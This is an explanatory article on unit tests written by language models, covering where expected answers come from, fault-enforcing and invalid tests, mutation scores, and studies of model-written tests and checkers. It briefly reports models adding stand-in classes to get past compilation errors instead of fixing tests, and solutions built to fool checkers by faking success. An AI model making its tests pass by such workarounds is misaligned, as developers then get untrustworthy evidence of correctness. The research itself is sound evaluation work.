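# Unit Tests Written by Language Models as Checks on Program Correctness

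## What a unit test checks and where its expected answer comes from

A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one part of a program, usually a single function, on a chosen input and checks the result. Programmers keep these tests beside the code and rerun them after each change. Writing them takes a lot of time. *Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which developers spent more than 15% of their time on it. Large language models, which are systems trained on large amounts of text and code to produce text from a prompt, now write a good share of these tests, often for code that a model also wrote. Whether such a test is evidence that the program is correct depends on the expected answer written in the test and where that answer came from.

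Zhang and colleagues split a unit test into a prefix, the statements that bring the code into a certain state, and an oracle, which defines what should hold in that state. Suppose a shop charges 5 for shipping on orders below 50 and nothing from 50 up. In the programming language Python, the function and one test for it look like this:

```
def shipping(order):
    return 0 if order >= 50 else 5

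assert shipping(50) == 0
```

The input is 50 and the expected result is 0. The last line is an assertion, which compares the actual result with the expected one and fails if they differ. The term "test oracle", which William Howden introduced in 1978, refers to whatever determines whether a program's output is right. In a unit test, the oracle is the expected result.

### The oracle problem

Someone has to know that 0 is the right answer. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) define the oracle problem as the challenge of distinguishing a system's correct behavior for a given input from behavior that may be incorrect. This is easy for the shipping rule. At the opposite extreme are the programs that Elaine Weyuker called non-testable in 1982. People write them to find an answer that nobody has yet, so there is nothing to compare the output with.

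For most software, the right answer exists or someone could work it out, but doing so takes time, and more tests take more time. Barr and colleagues observe in their survey that nearly four decades of research had made machines good at finding test inputs but had not settled what a program should do with them. When no document or second program provides the expected answer, a human tester must judge the output. Machine-generated inputs make that job harder because the tester must first understand the situation each input represents. In one set of case studies in the survey, people judged test strings faster and more accurately when the tool favored readable strings over arbitrary ones.

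### Three sources of an expected answer

The assertion would read the same whether the 0 in it came from a description of the task, the output of the code under test, or a trusted reference solution.

A description is any statement of what the program should do, from a formal specification to a docstring (the comment that documents a function) or a sentence such as "orders from 50 ship free". Whoever writes the test works out the answer for the chosen input from the description, so the answer doesn't depend on the code. But written documentation is often partial and ambiguous, as Barr and colleagues point out, and specifications, where they exist at all, go out of date quickly. If the shop's rule reads "free shipping over 50 or so", the test writer can't tell whether an order of exactly 50 ships free.

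The code under test can supply an expected answer for any input on which it runs. A test writer can run the function on 50 and copy the result into the test without knowing what the function should return. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, a review of 83 studies, explain that a test written this way catches later changes but not a fault that is already in the code.

A reference solution is a second program that someone has decided to trust. It produces an expected answer for every input, and the test compares that answer with the output of the program being tested. Barr and colleagues describe a pseudo-oracle, the older name for a reference solution, as a version produced by another team or written in another language. The test's reliability depends on how independent that version is. Mughal and Bilal rank an independently developed reference first, a comparison among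 existing programs second, and agreement among several programs from one model last. A single model can make the same mistake in each program it writes.

A reference also fixes behavior that the description leaves open, so a test based on it can reject a correct program. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a sorting function in *LLM-Based Test Generation*. If the requirement does not specify the order of items with equal keys, a test that expects one particular order will reject a valid program that uses a different one.

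Mughal and Bilal count seven sources for a verdict, including an earlier version of the same program, criteria that a person supplies for one judgment, and signs of failure such as a crash, which can be recognized without knowing the task. Only the model's own knowledge has no counterpart in the 2015 survey. If a programmer asks a model to test a function named `shipping` and gives no rule, the model will still produce a number, but nobody can inspect the grounds for it. Just over half of the 83 studies reach their verdicts without a specification. Mughal and Bilal assess any oracle by what one would point to in defending its verdict. They present their ordering of sources as a conceptual argument, without error rates to support it, and grant that a bad specification can be worth less than a well-checked reference program.

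The contents of a prompt do not show where a test's expected answer came from. Among the studies of oracle writing that *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) classified, 75% gave the model the program under test, 30% a specification and 20% other documentation. A model may use the code only to learn how to import and call the function, or it may take the expected result from the code. Liang and colleagues therefore record these two uses separately. They also note that when one model writes a docstring from faulty code and a second model writes tests from the docstring alone, the expected answers still derive from the faulty code.

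### Why older generators used the code's own output

Test generators existed long before language models, and two of the best known, EvoSuite and Randoop, both for Java, take their expected answers from the code under test. EvoSuite uses a genetic algorithm to evolve sets of tests, favoring those that reach more of the program's branches. Randoop strings together method calls pseudo-randomly and runs them. Both tools add the assertions afterwards. *Automatic Generation of Unit Regression Tests*, an early paper on the technique, describes running the input on the current version of the program, calling methods that report the state of the result, and writing each reported value into an assertion. In EvoSuite's description, the assertions "concisely summarize the current behavior".

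EvoSuite takes as input the compiled class and the code it depends on, which don't specify what the program should do, such as what price a shop wanted to charge. Fraser, Staats and colleagues (2015) explain in *Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?* that, without a specification, the tool bases its assertions on observed behavior, and a developer must correct them where the code is wrong. Software of that period could also make little use of ordinary prose. According to Barr and colleagues, using documentation as an oracle, or source of expected answers, had often been left to human testers.

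A program's recorded output is a sensible standard for regression testing, which checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. According to the Randoop manual (2024), the tool's regression tests all pass when generated and fail later if the program's behavior changes. Randoop also writes a separate file of tests that reveal errors, but by default it bases these only on rules that hold for nearly all code, such as that an object must equal itself. It does not treat an exception as an error by default, because it has no information about which inputs a method is supposed to handle. A binary search, for example, may rightly fail on an unsorted list.

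Fraser and colleagues ran two experiments in which 97 people in all wrote tests for small Java classes with planted faults, either by hand or starting from EvoSuite's output. The tool raised coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, by up to 300%, but produced no measurable gain in the number of faults people found. This fits the idea that running the code is easier than working out what it should do. The classes were small and most participants in the first experiment came from a university department, so the result may not carry over to professionals working on large systems. Language models, unlike the older tools, can read a description of what the code should do, yet *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) still calls generating assertions that capture intended behavior a fundamental challenge.

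### Four outcomes

Suppose the programmer types `>` where the shipping function needs `>=`, so that shipping is free only for orders above 50. The correct and faulty programs differ only on an order of exactly 50, for which the correct one returns 0 and the faulty one returns 5. A test that runs on both programs has four possible outcomes.

| Test | Correct program | Faulty program | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
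| 50 gives 0 | passes | fails | fault-revealing |
| 50 gives 5 | fails | passes | fault-enforcing |
| 80 gives 0 | passes | passes | weak |
| 30 gives 4 | fails | fails | invalid |

A generator would write the fault-enforcing test if it ran the faulty code on 50 and recorded the result. The test hides the fault by passing now, and it will fail once someone repairs the function. The weak test has the right expected answer, but its input never reaches the fault. The invalid test has an expected answer of 4, which neither program returns. An arithmetic mistake or an invented discount would produce it.

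These names describe a test in relation to a particular pair of programs. The weak test would reveal the fault in a program that charged every customer 5, and the invalid test would enforce the fault in one that charged 4 on small orders. The names also depend on which program counts as correct. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) sorts tests for real Java faults in this way, running each test on the faulty version and on its repair, and treating the repair as correct. It calls fault-revealing tests "effective" and fault-enforcing ones "misguided". In its table, a "positive" is a test that flags a fault, but other papers do not always use the word this way.

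Separating weak tests from fault-enforcing ones is worthwhile. Zhao and colleagues criticize an earlier measure that counted every test that passed on faulty code as misled by that code. In their data, on average more than 90% of such tests also passed on the repaired code, so they were only weak.

### Mutants, acceptance rate and rejection rate

Matched pairs of faulty and repaired programs are laborious to collect, so testers also make faults on purpose. A mutant is a copy of a program with one small fault inserted. Here are four mutants of the correct shipping function:

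- A replaces `>=` with `>`, the fault from above.
- B moves the threshold from 50 to 60.
- C raises the fee from 5 to 6.
- D replaces `>= 50` with `> 49`.

If orders come only in whole amounts, D behaves exactly like the original and no test can tell them apart. The mutation score is the share of mutants, excluding equivalent ones like D, on which at least one test fails. A suite of two tests, 80 gives 0 and 30 gives 5, detects C but neither A nor B, so its score is one out of three. With a third test, 50 gives 0, the suite detects all three. Papers differ over the denominator. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, divide by all the mutants generated, which would make the larger suite's score three out of four.

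A mutation score depends on the correctness of the program that testers start from. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) explain in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* that the method needs a suite that passes on the original code. This requirement excludes tests that expose a fault already in that code. If testers start from the faulty shipping function, the test that expects 0 for an input of 50 fails and is dropped, while the test that expects 5 stays. The remaining test even raises the score, because one mutant changes `>` back to `>=`, which restores the correct program, and the test fails on it. Researchers also debate how well mutants represent the faults that programmers make, so measured scores should be read with that in mind.

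Two further rates are measured over a collection of programs. The acceptance rate is the share of correct programs that a test or suite passes, and the rejection rate is the share of faulty programs that it fails. With the original and D as the correct programs and A, B and C as the faulty ones, the four tests score as follows.

| Test | Acceptance rate | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 gives 0 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
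| 50 gives 5 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| 80 gives 0 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| 30 gives 4 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 3 |

The invalid test fails every program, so its rejection rate is perfect. Neither the rejection rate nor the acceptance rate is very informative without the other. An invalid test is more harmful in a suite, because if a program must pass every test, one invalid test reduces the whole suite's acceptance rate to zero.

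Barr and colleagues use two stricter terms for oracles. An oracle is complete if it accepts all correct behavior, and sound if all the behavior it accepts is correct. Completeness gives an acceptance rate of 100%, but soundness alone does not guarantee a rejection rate of 100%, because the test's input must also trigger the fault. For example, the test that 80 gives 0 has a correct expected answer but rejects none of the three faulty programs.

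### What a pass is worth as evidence

A developer who runs a generated test usually has no reference solution to hand and sees only a pass or a fail. How far that should move anyone's opinion of the code is a question for Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let p be the probability that the code is correct before the test runs, a the chance that correct code passes (the acceptance rate), and b the chance that faulty code passes (one minus the rejection rate). Then

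P(correct given pass) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

and, for a failure,

P(correct given fail) = p(1 − a) / (p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)).

In a hypothetical example, 70% of programs are correct (p = 0.7), 90% of correct programs pass the test (a = 0.9), and 40% of faulty programs pass it (b = 0.4). Of 1,000 programs, 700 are correct and 630 of those pass, while 300 are faulty and 120 of those pass. Since 630 of the 750 passing programs are correct, a pass raises the probability that a program is correct from 0.7 to 0.84, which is useful but not conclusive. Of the 250 programs that fail, 70 are correct, so 28% of the failures are false alarms.

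Confidence in the code after a pass depends on the ratio of a, the chance that correct code passes, to b, the chance that faulty code passes. If the tests reach more faults and b falls to 0.1, a pass raises confidence from 0.7 to 0.95. If b stays the same but no expected answer is ever wrong, so that a is 1, a pass raises confidence to only 0.85, though a failure then proves the code faulty. If the tests tend to enforce faults, a pass can lower confidence. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.9, it drops from 0.7 to about 0.51.

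The source of the expected answer affects the same two numbers, a and b. If a tool records the output of the code under test and then runs the test on that same code, correct and faulty programs both pass every time, unless their output varies from run to run. Both a and b are then 1, and the probability stays at 0.7 however many such tests there are. A milder version of this problem occurs when one model writes both the program and the test from a description. If it misreads "from 50" as "above 50" in both, the test agrees with the code and the fault stays hidden. Such shared errors make b higher for the model's own code than it would be if measured on other people's faults. They also mean that we can't simply multiply the evidence from many tests.

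The starting probability p that the code is correct also matters, most of all when a test fails. If p = 0.95, correct code passes the test with probability a = 0.9, and incorrect code passes with probability b = 0.4, then the code still has a 0.76 probability of being correct after a failure, so it makes sense to check the test first.

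## Tests written from a task description: wrong answers and invented requirements

A model that writes a test from the description alone can't copy a fault from the code, but it has to work out the expected answer without a working program to check it against.

Suppose the description reads "orders from 50 ship free, smaller orders cost 5". To write a test, the model interprets the rule, picks an input such as 50, works out that shipping should cost 0, and writes the assertion. Each step can go wrong. A model that takes "from 50" to mean "above 50" will expect 5. It might pick an order of −10, for which the rule has no sensible answer. If the shop applied three discounts in a row, the model could understand them all but get the arithmetic wrong. And the assertion might require the text "0.00" from a function that correctly returns the number 0.

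In *Consistency Meets Verification*, Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026) examined a random sample of 100 tests that models had written from descriptions of Python tasks and that failed on the reference solution. Two graduate students sorted the tests by cause of failure, agreeing on 79%, and a third student settled the rest.

| Cause | Share | What it would look like for the shipping function |
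|---|---|---|
| Expects behavior that the description doesn't request | 28% | an error message for an order of 0 |
| Calls a wrong function or passes wrong arguments | 19% | `shipping(50, "USD")` |
| Misunderstands the logic | 15% | small orders ship free |
| Misreads an edge case | 12% | 50 gives 5 |
| Description is ambiguous or incomplete | 12% | "free over 50 or so" |
| Input breaks a stated condition | 7% | an order given as the word "fifty" |
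| Wrong output format | 7% | the text "0.00" |

About 40% of these tests were wrong about something the task description left open, while 27% were based on a misreading of something it stated. The sample is small, and the 28% in the first row could easily be 20% or 37% in a larger one. Taherkhani and colleagues call all of these tests invalid, but nobody ran them on a faulty program, so the label covers fault-enforcing tests as well as strictly invalid ones.

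### Working out the answer

When a generated test is wrong, the mistake is usually in the expected output rather than the input. *Nexus* (2025) had GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, write tests from the descriptions in seven standard benchmarks, then examined each wrong test by hand to find the cause. On six of the benchmarks, the expected output was at fault in 80% to 91% of the wrong tests, and on the seventh, no wrong test had a bad input. This count doesn't distinguish cases where the model misread the task from cases where it understood the task but miscalculated.

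Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DuET*, came closer to isolating the calculation by giving models a description and a ready-made input and asking only for the output. On 442 such problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark built from programming contests, GPT-4-Turbo was right 65.8% of the time. The benchmark's public leaderboard lists GPT-4o at 73.5% and the much smaller Llama-3-8B at 27.2%. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to current models' error rates.

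A model can get from the description to the output in two ways. It can write a program and run it on the input, or it can write rough steps and reason through them. Han and colleagues compared the two for GPT-4-Turbo on a subset of 76 problems. When the program was correct, running it naturally gave the right output every time, while reasoning through the steps did so 86.7% of the time. When the program contained a mistake, running it gave the right output only 39.4% of the time. A vote that combined both methods was 81.1% accurate on the full set of 442 problems.

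Running a program is the more dependable method if the program is correct, but nobody has checked that program, and it may share errors with the code under test if the same model wrote both.

### Requirements that the task never stated

A model can also understand the task, calculate correctly and still write a bad test, because the task leaves a detail open and the test requires one particular choice. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) gives the example of a function that formats a duration. A generated test expects "1h 0m 0s" for one hour, but the correct output is "1h". Either format would be reasonable if the model hadn't been told which to use.

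They measured how often this happens with 18 small Python tasks, each with a short ticket (a developer's work request) that omits some edge cases. One ticket asks for a function that expands "a-b" into the list of whole numbers from a to b, but doesn't specify what should happen with "5-1", "1-2-3" or an empty string. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote tests under two conditions. In the first, it was given only the ticket and told to test invalid inputs and edge cases. In the second, it was also given the full list of rules for the task and wrote one test per rule. The number of tests was the same in both conditions, and the model never took expected answers from the code.

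Test suites written from the ticket alone rejected correct code 33% of the time, while suites written with the list of rules never did. In a version where Python's standard library defined correct behavior, tests written from the ticket alone rejected correct code 68% of the time.

The rules also helped the tests catch faults. Tests written from the list of rules caught all 30 faulty programs, and tests written from the same rules in an ordinary paragraph caught 27. When the model had no rules but first planned which cases to cover, its tests caught 2. Writing more tests without the rules made little difference, and even eight suites combined caught far fewer faults than the suite that used the rules. A tester who doesn't know whether "5-1" should give an error or an empty list can't find out by writing another test.

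I would not read the 33% as a general error rate for the model, however.

Haeri and Ghelichi chose tasks whose tickets leave out what the hidden rules require, so a person with the same ticket would also have had to guess. On eight other tasks, with clear tickets but difficult algorithms, the list of rules made no difference. To address the suspicion that they had picked edge cases to suit their method, they added six tasks with rules from published standards, such as the rule for the check digit in a book's ISBN. On these six tasks, tests written from the ticket caught 32% of the faults, while tests written from the rules caught all of them.

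*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports an apparently conflicting result. Giving models a description of the intended behavior improved their tests only slightly, and people still had to check the expected answers. But the descriptions were the original prompts for the programming tasks, which the paper calls under-specified, so they gave the models little information for writing tests.

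### How many tests fail on correct code

Taherkhani and colleagues also measured how many tests written from descriptions pass on the reference solution. They used two sets of Python tasks. BigCodeBench-Hard has realistic tasks that use many software libraries, and Less Basic Python Problems has 161 hand-written puzzles designed not to overlap with older benchmarks. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for tests written in one go. The second is for a slower method, in which the model drafts a test without the expected answer, completes it several times, and keeps the most common completion.

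| Model | BigCodeBench-Hard | Less Basic Python Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 62%, then 76% | 54%, then 73% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61%, then 72% | 70%, then 77% |
| Gemma 12B | 35%, then 51% | 38%, then 53% |

Even with the slower method, about a quarter of the tests from the two better models failed on correct code. Voting removes errors that vary between attempts, but not a misreading that the model repeats each time. These figures were measured before any tests were filtered by agreement with candidate programs.

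*On the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Unit Test Generation* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reported that between 34.44% and 61.78% of generated tests were syntactically invalid, and the errors it describes are compilation errors. Such tests never run, so they cannot give a wrong verdict, and the figure does not measure how often generated tests do. It is nevertheless often cited in that context, as 34–62% of tests being invalid. Taherkhani and colleagues cite it too, and attribute it mainly to models inventing plausible but incorrect code.

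Yang and colleagues also used a different set-up, in which every prompt contained the method's code. They tested GPT-4 and five open models (CodeLlama 7B and 13B, Phind-CodeLlama 34B, and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and 33B) on 778 methods from 17 Java projects. The most common error, at 31% of the invalid tests, was a name that didn't exist in the project. Another 17% passed the wrong number or type of arguments. So the range shows how well models from 2024 and earlier could write Java that compiles when given the code. It doesn't show how often their tests expected wrong answers, or how well they could write tests from a description.

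The problem persists with newer models. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) found that only about half of the tests from a plain prompt passed, and attributed the failures to both syntactic and semantic errors. In several cases, the models responded to a compilation error by adding a new class to stand in for existing code instead of correcting the test. With the plain prompt and with four specialized tools, the models added classes or interfaces in 4% to 6% of the files they generated.

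### Oracles from business requirements

In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (July 2026), Ma and Eistv gave models descriptions of the kind a manager might write. They started from ten real faults in Lang, a Java project in the public Defects4J collection of faults and their repairs. For each fault, they compared the code before and after the repair, wrote a plain-language requirement by hand, and wrote a reference oracle that captured what they took the repair to mean. They then gave five models the requirement and the names needed to make their code compile, and each model wrote its own oracle in Java. This is harder than writing a single assertion, because the oracle has to give the right answer for inputs the model hasn't seen.

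On average, DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the reference oracle on 89% of the cases, Llama-3-70B on 87%, Qwen3-Coder on 84%, Gemma-3n on 71% and Mistral-7B on 66%. All five did perfectly on a fault about time zones but badly on one about choosing a number type from the count of decimal digits. Four of the five agreed slightly more with the reference oracle than with the program's actual behavior, by two to three percentage points, as one would expect from models that had read the requirement and not the code.

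Ten faults from one project can't support much more than this conclusion. The same two people wrote the requirements, the reference oracle and the test cases, so the scores measure agreement with their reading of each repair. They also left out oracles that didn't compile, which helped the score of Mistral-7B, the only model with a missing case.

Ma and Eistv also found no detectable link between how ambiguous or technical a requirement was and how well the models did. The most negative correlation they report is −0.50, which, with ten data points, is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.86 to +0.19. The study could therefore have missed a strong effect of unclear requirements. It is best treated as a pilot, which is what Ma and Eistv call it.

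### Checking programs written from task instructions

In a much larger measurement, *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) had 19 models write checkers for 222 tasks from six existing benchmarks. A checker is a program that receives a proposed solution and returns pass or fail. The models worked as agents, so they could run commands and revise their work over many steps. They had the same instruction and environment as someone solving the task, but no reference solution.

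These checkers are broader than unit tests. Depending on the task, a checker inspects a list of calls to outside tools (95 tasks), the final state of a simulated bank or shop (80 tasks), or a set of changes to a code repository (47 tasks). For the code tasks, the models could also read and run the unrepaired program. As with a unit test written from a description, the writer of a checker must decide from an instruction what every correct solution has to do and what can vary between solutions.

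Yin and colleagues ran each finished checker on hidden cases, 4,993 in all. Of these, 1,566 were valid solutions, consisting of one reference solution per task and 1,344 variants. Some variants had only cosmetic changes, while others solved the task differently. The remaining 3,427 cases were invalid. Most contained ordinary errors, and 798 were attacks, solutions built to fool a checker, for instance by faking a sign of success.

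Every model's checkers rejected invalid solutions more reliably than they accepted valid ones. Acceptance rates ranged from 21.1% to 70.2% and rejection rates from 79.2% to 96.3%. The table shows some of these rates, in percent.

| Model | Acceptance, all tasks | Rejection, all tasks | Acceptance, code tasks | Rejection, code tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 67.4 | 94.6 | 78.3 | 97.5 |
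| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7 | 86.3 | 63.4 | 95.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2 | 83.2 | 79.5 | 97.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 56.8 | 96.0 | 54.5 | 95.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 35.2 | 87.1 | 0.0 | 93.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.7 | 82.5 | 4.3 | 69.9 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1 | 89.5 | 6.4 | 88.0 |

GPT-6-astra came first on the benchmark's main score, which adds the acceptance and rejection rates and subtracts 100, so a checker that always gives the same answer scores zero. A crash or timeout counts as a miss whether the checker should have accepted or rejected. Results also depended on the software used to run the model. Claude Opus 4.8 rose to 75.8% acceptance and 90.4% rejection in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the best result of all 36 combinations. Four OpenAI models did worse in OpenAI's tool, Codex, than in the common set-up.

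#### Checkers that reject everything

The averages don't show that most checkers accepted either all valid solutions or none. In a separate run of GPT-6-astra at low reasoning effort, 123 of the 222 checkers accepted every valid solution to their task, 76 accepted none, and only 23 fell in between. Of the 76, all but one rejected every solution they received, valid or not, so about a third of all the checkers were useless. The remaining 147 checkers were generally good, accepting about 97% of valid solutions and rejecting about 92% of invalid ones.

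The pattern holds across nine models with detailed records, where checkers that reject everything produced between 87.9% and 96.0% of all wrongful rejections. These checkers also inflate the rejection rates, as an invalid test does.

Yin and colleagues read the code and working records for 16 GPT-6-astra checkers that had rejected valid solutions because of a condition the task didn't contain. Running a checker on a single valid solution should expose this problem. The agents did write trial solutions, but their tests failed to reveal it for two reasons.

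In eight of the 16, no valid trial solution passed, but the agent delivered the checker anyway, admitting in its final message that the validation was incomplete. One of these checkers, for a bank task, had a list of permitted operations that left out a harmless query the task allowed. The agent's trial solution didn't use that query, and the trial failed because the agent had used up its 20 permitted runs in the environment. On the hidden cases, the checker rejected all nine valid solutions. Another checker had to recognize three office items in an order, but its list of office words lacked "headphones", so it counted only two and also rejected all nine valid solutions.

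In the other eight, the trial solution passed because it relied on the same assumption as the checker. One task, from the Python web framework Django, was to fix certain database queries. The checker rejected any change to a file named `__init__.py`, although such files can hold ordinary code in Django. The agent's trial fix changed a different file, `query.py`, and passed. All four valid solutions among the hidden cases changed an `__init__.py` file, so the checker rejected them all without running them.

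Trying a correct repair outside `query.py` would have helped. More trial repairs to `query.py` would not have, and neither would faulty repairs, because the agent would see the same verdict whether the checker rejected them for the right reason or the wrong one. In another run, the same model wrote a checker for this task that accepted all four valid solutions and rejected all ten invalid ones. Its trial repairs also changed only `query.py`, so it did better because of a better check rather than wider testing. Yin and colleagues picked the 16 checkers to explain failures, so the even split between the two reasons does not show how common each is in general.

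#### The 47 code tasks

The code tasks are the closest to ordinary software testing. Averaged over the 19 models, the checkers accepted 40.2% of valid code changes and rejected 90.6% of invalid ones. The average acceptance rate was 79.2% for tool calls and 27.7% for the simulated environments. The rate for tool calls may be high because a tool call leaves little room for variation, whereas programmers can repair the same fault in several ways.

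The models differ far more on code than the average suggests. Checkers from Kimi K3 and GPT-6-astra accepted nearly four in five valid changes and rejected 97.5% of the invalid ones, while those from GPT-5.1 accepted none of the valid changes. No attack on a code task succeeded for 17 of the 19 models, but these include GPT-5.1, whose checkers blocked attacks by rejecting everything.

### Errors in human-written benchmark tests

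People also write faulty checkers. Yin and colleagues audited the checkers that came with their initial 267 tasks and dropped 45 tasks (17%) for confirmed defects. In 35 of the 45, the software that read the test results for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, counted skipped tests as passed. Two more Terminal-Bench tasks had other faults. Outside Terminal-Bench, the audit removed 8 of 230 tasks. Five had answer keys that contradicted the task's own rules about default values, and in three the software misread the test report or gave full credit for an empty one. Most of these defects let bad solutions through, which is the opposite of the models' usual error.

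OpenAI found many tests that reject good solutions when it examined SWE-bench Verified, the source of the 47 code tasks. Each of the benchmark's 500 tasks gives a model a real problem report from an open-source Python project, and hidden tests taken from the project's own repair check whether the model's repair works. Three software engineers had vetted each task in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers then reviewed each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these tasks.

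In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't mention. For example, the tests for one task from the code-checking tool pylint import a function called `get_annotation`. The problem report never names that function, so a correct fix that calls it something else fails before any test runs. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests checked behavior that the description left out. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one problem with a function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three problems.

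OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because a strong model kept failing them, and bad tests can cause such failures, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500, and the true share is higher if any of the other 362 are flawed too.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place, but later withdrew the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. The faults included tests that were too strict and tests that were too weak to detect an incomplete fix. OpenAI says the strict tests arose because programmers wrote them to confirm a particular change and had no reason to allow for every other way of solving the problem.

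*Good Benchmarks* (2026) describes the same habit among people who write benchmark tasks from scratch. They often derive the checker from their own solution, so it rejects other correct ones. The paper suggests watching several agents attempt the task and deciding which unexpected approaches are legitimate. However, deciding what counts as an unstated requirement takes judgment. In one case it mentions, a model acting as a judge rated an instruction insufficient because a test assumed a person was shorter than three meters.

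These human figures are not directly comparable to the models' acceptance rates because they count flawed tasks rather than rejected solutions. Programmers who write tests for a finished repair can also run them on that repair, which rules out a test that rejects everything. The models in *VerifierBench* had no correct solution to run their tests on unless they wrote one themselves.

The human errors also affect how far to trust the models' scores on code. In *VerifierBench*, every code case's label matches the result of SWE-bench Verified's own tests. Yin and colleagues checked those tests against the variants they had built, but warn that agreement between the two doesn't prove either right. If the tests for some of the 47 tasks are too strict in a way that no variant revealed, the set of valid solutions is too narrow, and a checker's real acceptance rate could differ from the measured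 one.

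## Tests written from existing code: treating a fault as the intended behavior

When the code already exists, the prompt for writing its tests usually includes it, and a model can take the expected answer from the code instead of working it out from a description. If the shipping function has `>` where it should have `>=`, the model can follow the comparison for an order of 50, even without running the code, and write a test that expects the wrong result, 5.

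Zhao and colleagues illustrate it in their study of real Java faults with number 14 from the Lang project in Defects4J. The method `StringUtils.equals` should compare the contents of two pieces of text, whatever type of object holds them. Java can store "abc" as a `String` or as a `StringBuilder`, an editable version, and the method should treat the two as equal. The faulty version hands the job to the `equals` method that belongs to `String`, which returns true only when the other object is also a `String`. From this code, a model wrote a test that expects the two to be unequal. When a description of the method replaced the code, the test expected the opposite. Reduced to one line each, the tests are:

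```
// written from the faulty code
assertFalse(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));

// written from a description
assertTrue(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));
```

The first test is fault-enforcing. Its input is well chosen because it reaches the fault, and only the expected answer is wrong. EvoSuite would have generated the same assertion for that input, since it bases assertions only on the program's output. The model had other clues, such as the method's name and a parameter type that covers both kinds of text. Since 2024, researchers have been measuring how often models follow the code despite such clues.

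### First measurements

In a 2024 study, Konstantinou and colleagues gave models a method from one of 24 Java projects, together with a test and its correct assertion, and asked whether the assertion was right. They then asked again with a mutant in place of the correct method. The assertion was correct both times, so a model that judged by the intended behavior should have given the same answer. GPT-4o-mini accepted 60% of the assertions with the correct code and 47% with the mutants. The rate fell from 55% to 39% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 81% to 72% for Codestral, a model specialized in code. In these runs, the prompt also included the docstring and the whole class.

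A later revision of the paper added GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. It accepted 92% of the assertions shown beside correct code, far more than the older models did, but only 65% of those shown beside mutants, the largest drop of any model.

Descriptive names helped the models work out what the code should do. A name such as `shouldThrowForExistingPath` describes the intended behavior. When the researchers replaced test and variable names in developer-written tests with names like `test0` and `var0`, accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points. Warning GPT-4o-mini that the code might be buggy, or having it summarize the method first, did not change the pattern.

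However, judging an assertion is a different task from writing one. The models in the study wrote their own assertions only for correct code, so the study couldn't measure how often a model writes a test that treats a fault as the intended behavior.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, had eleven models write tests for 470 small Python tasks. The faulty programs in the study were failed attempts by the same group of models. Each model worked from five prompts. The table gives the share of its tests that passed on the correct program, averaged over the models and three collections of tasks.

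| The prompt contains | Tests that pass on the correct program |
|---|---|
| Description and correct code | 73.9% |
| Description only | 72.4% |
| Correct code only | 62.3% |
| Description and faulty code | 47.1% |
| Faulty code only | 47.0% |

By this measure, adding the description did not offset the effect of the faulty code, but it did help the tests find the fault. Tests that pass on the correct program caught 42% of the faulty programs when the models had only the code, 63% when they had both the code and the description, and 69% when they had only the description.

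Huang and colleagues also report that faulty code lowered the share of tests that passed by 8.5 points when the model had written the code itself, and by 17.1 points when the code came from elsewhere. Results for individual models vary widely around these averages, and for some models the effect changes direction from one collection of tasks to another. The smaller drop also doesn't necessarily mean better tests, because a model that misread the task when it wrote the code may misread it again when it writes the test, whichever program it is shown.

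### Separating copied faults from weak tests

Huang and colleagues measured how far the code had misled the models by the share of tests that passed on the faulty program. This share was 34.8% when the model was given the faulty code and 26.3% when it was given the correct code. Zhao and colleagues rejected this measure because it counts weak tests as evidence that the model was misled.

The figures still contain some information about copying. A test that passes on the correct program is either fault-revealing or weak, and a test that passes on the faulty program is either fault-enforcing or weak. Subtracting one share from the other therefore cancels the weak tests:

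share passing on correct code − share passing on faulty code = share fault-revealing − share fault-enforcing

With correct code alone in the prompt, fault-revealing tests lead fault-enforcing ones by 62.3 − 26.3 = 36.0 points. With faulty code alone, the lead falls by about two thirds, to 47.0 − 34.8 = 12.2 points. The subtraction doesn't show how much of this drop came from new fault-enforcing tests and how much from missing fault-revealing ones. Finding out requires running every test on both programs and classifying each test.

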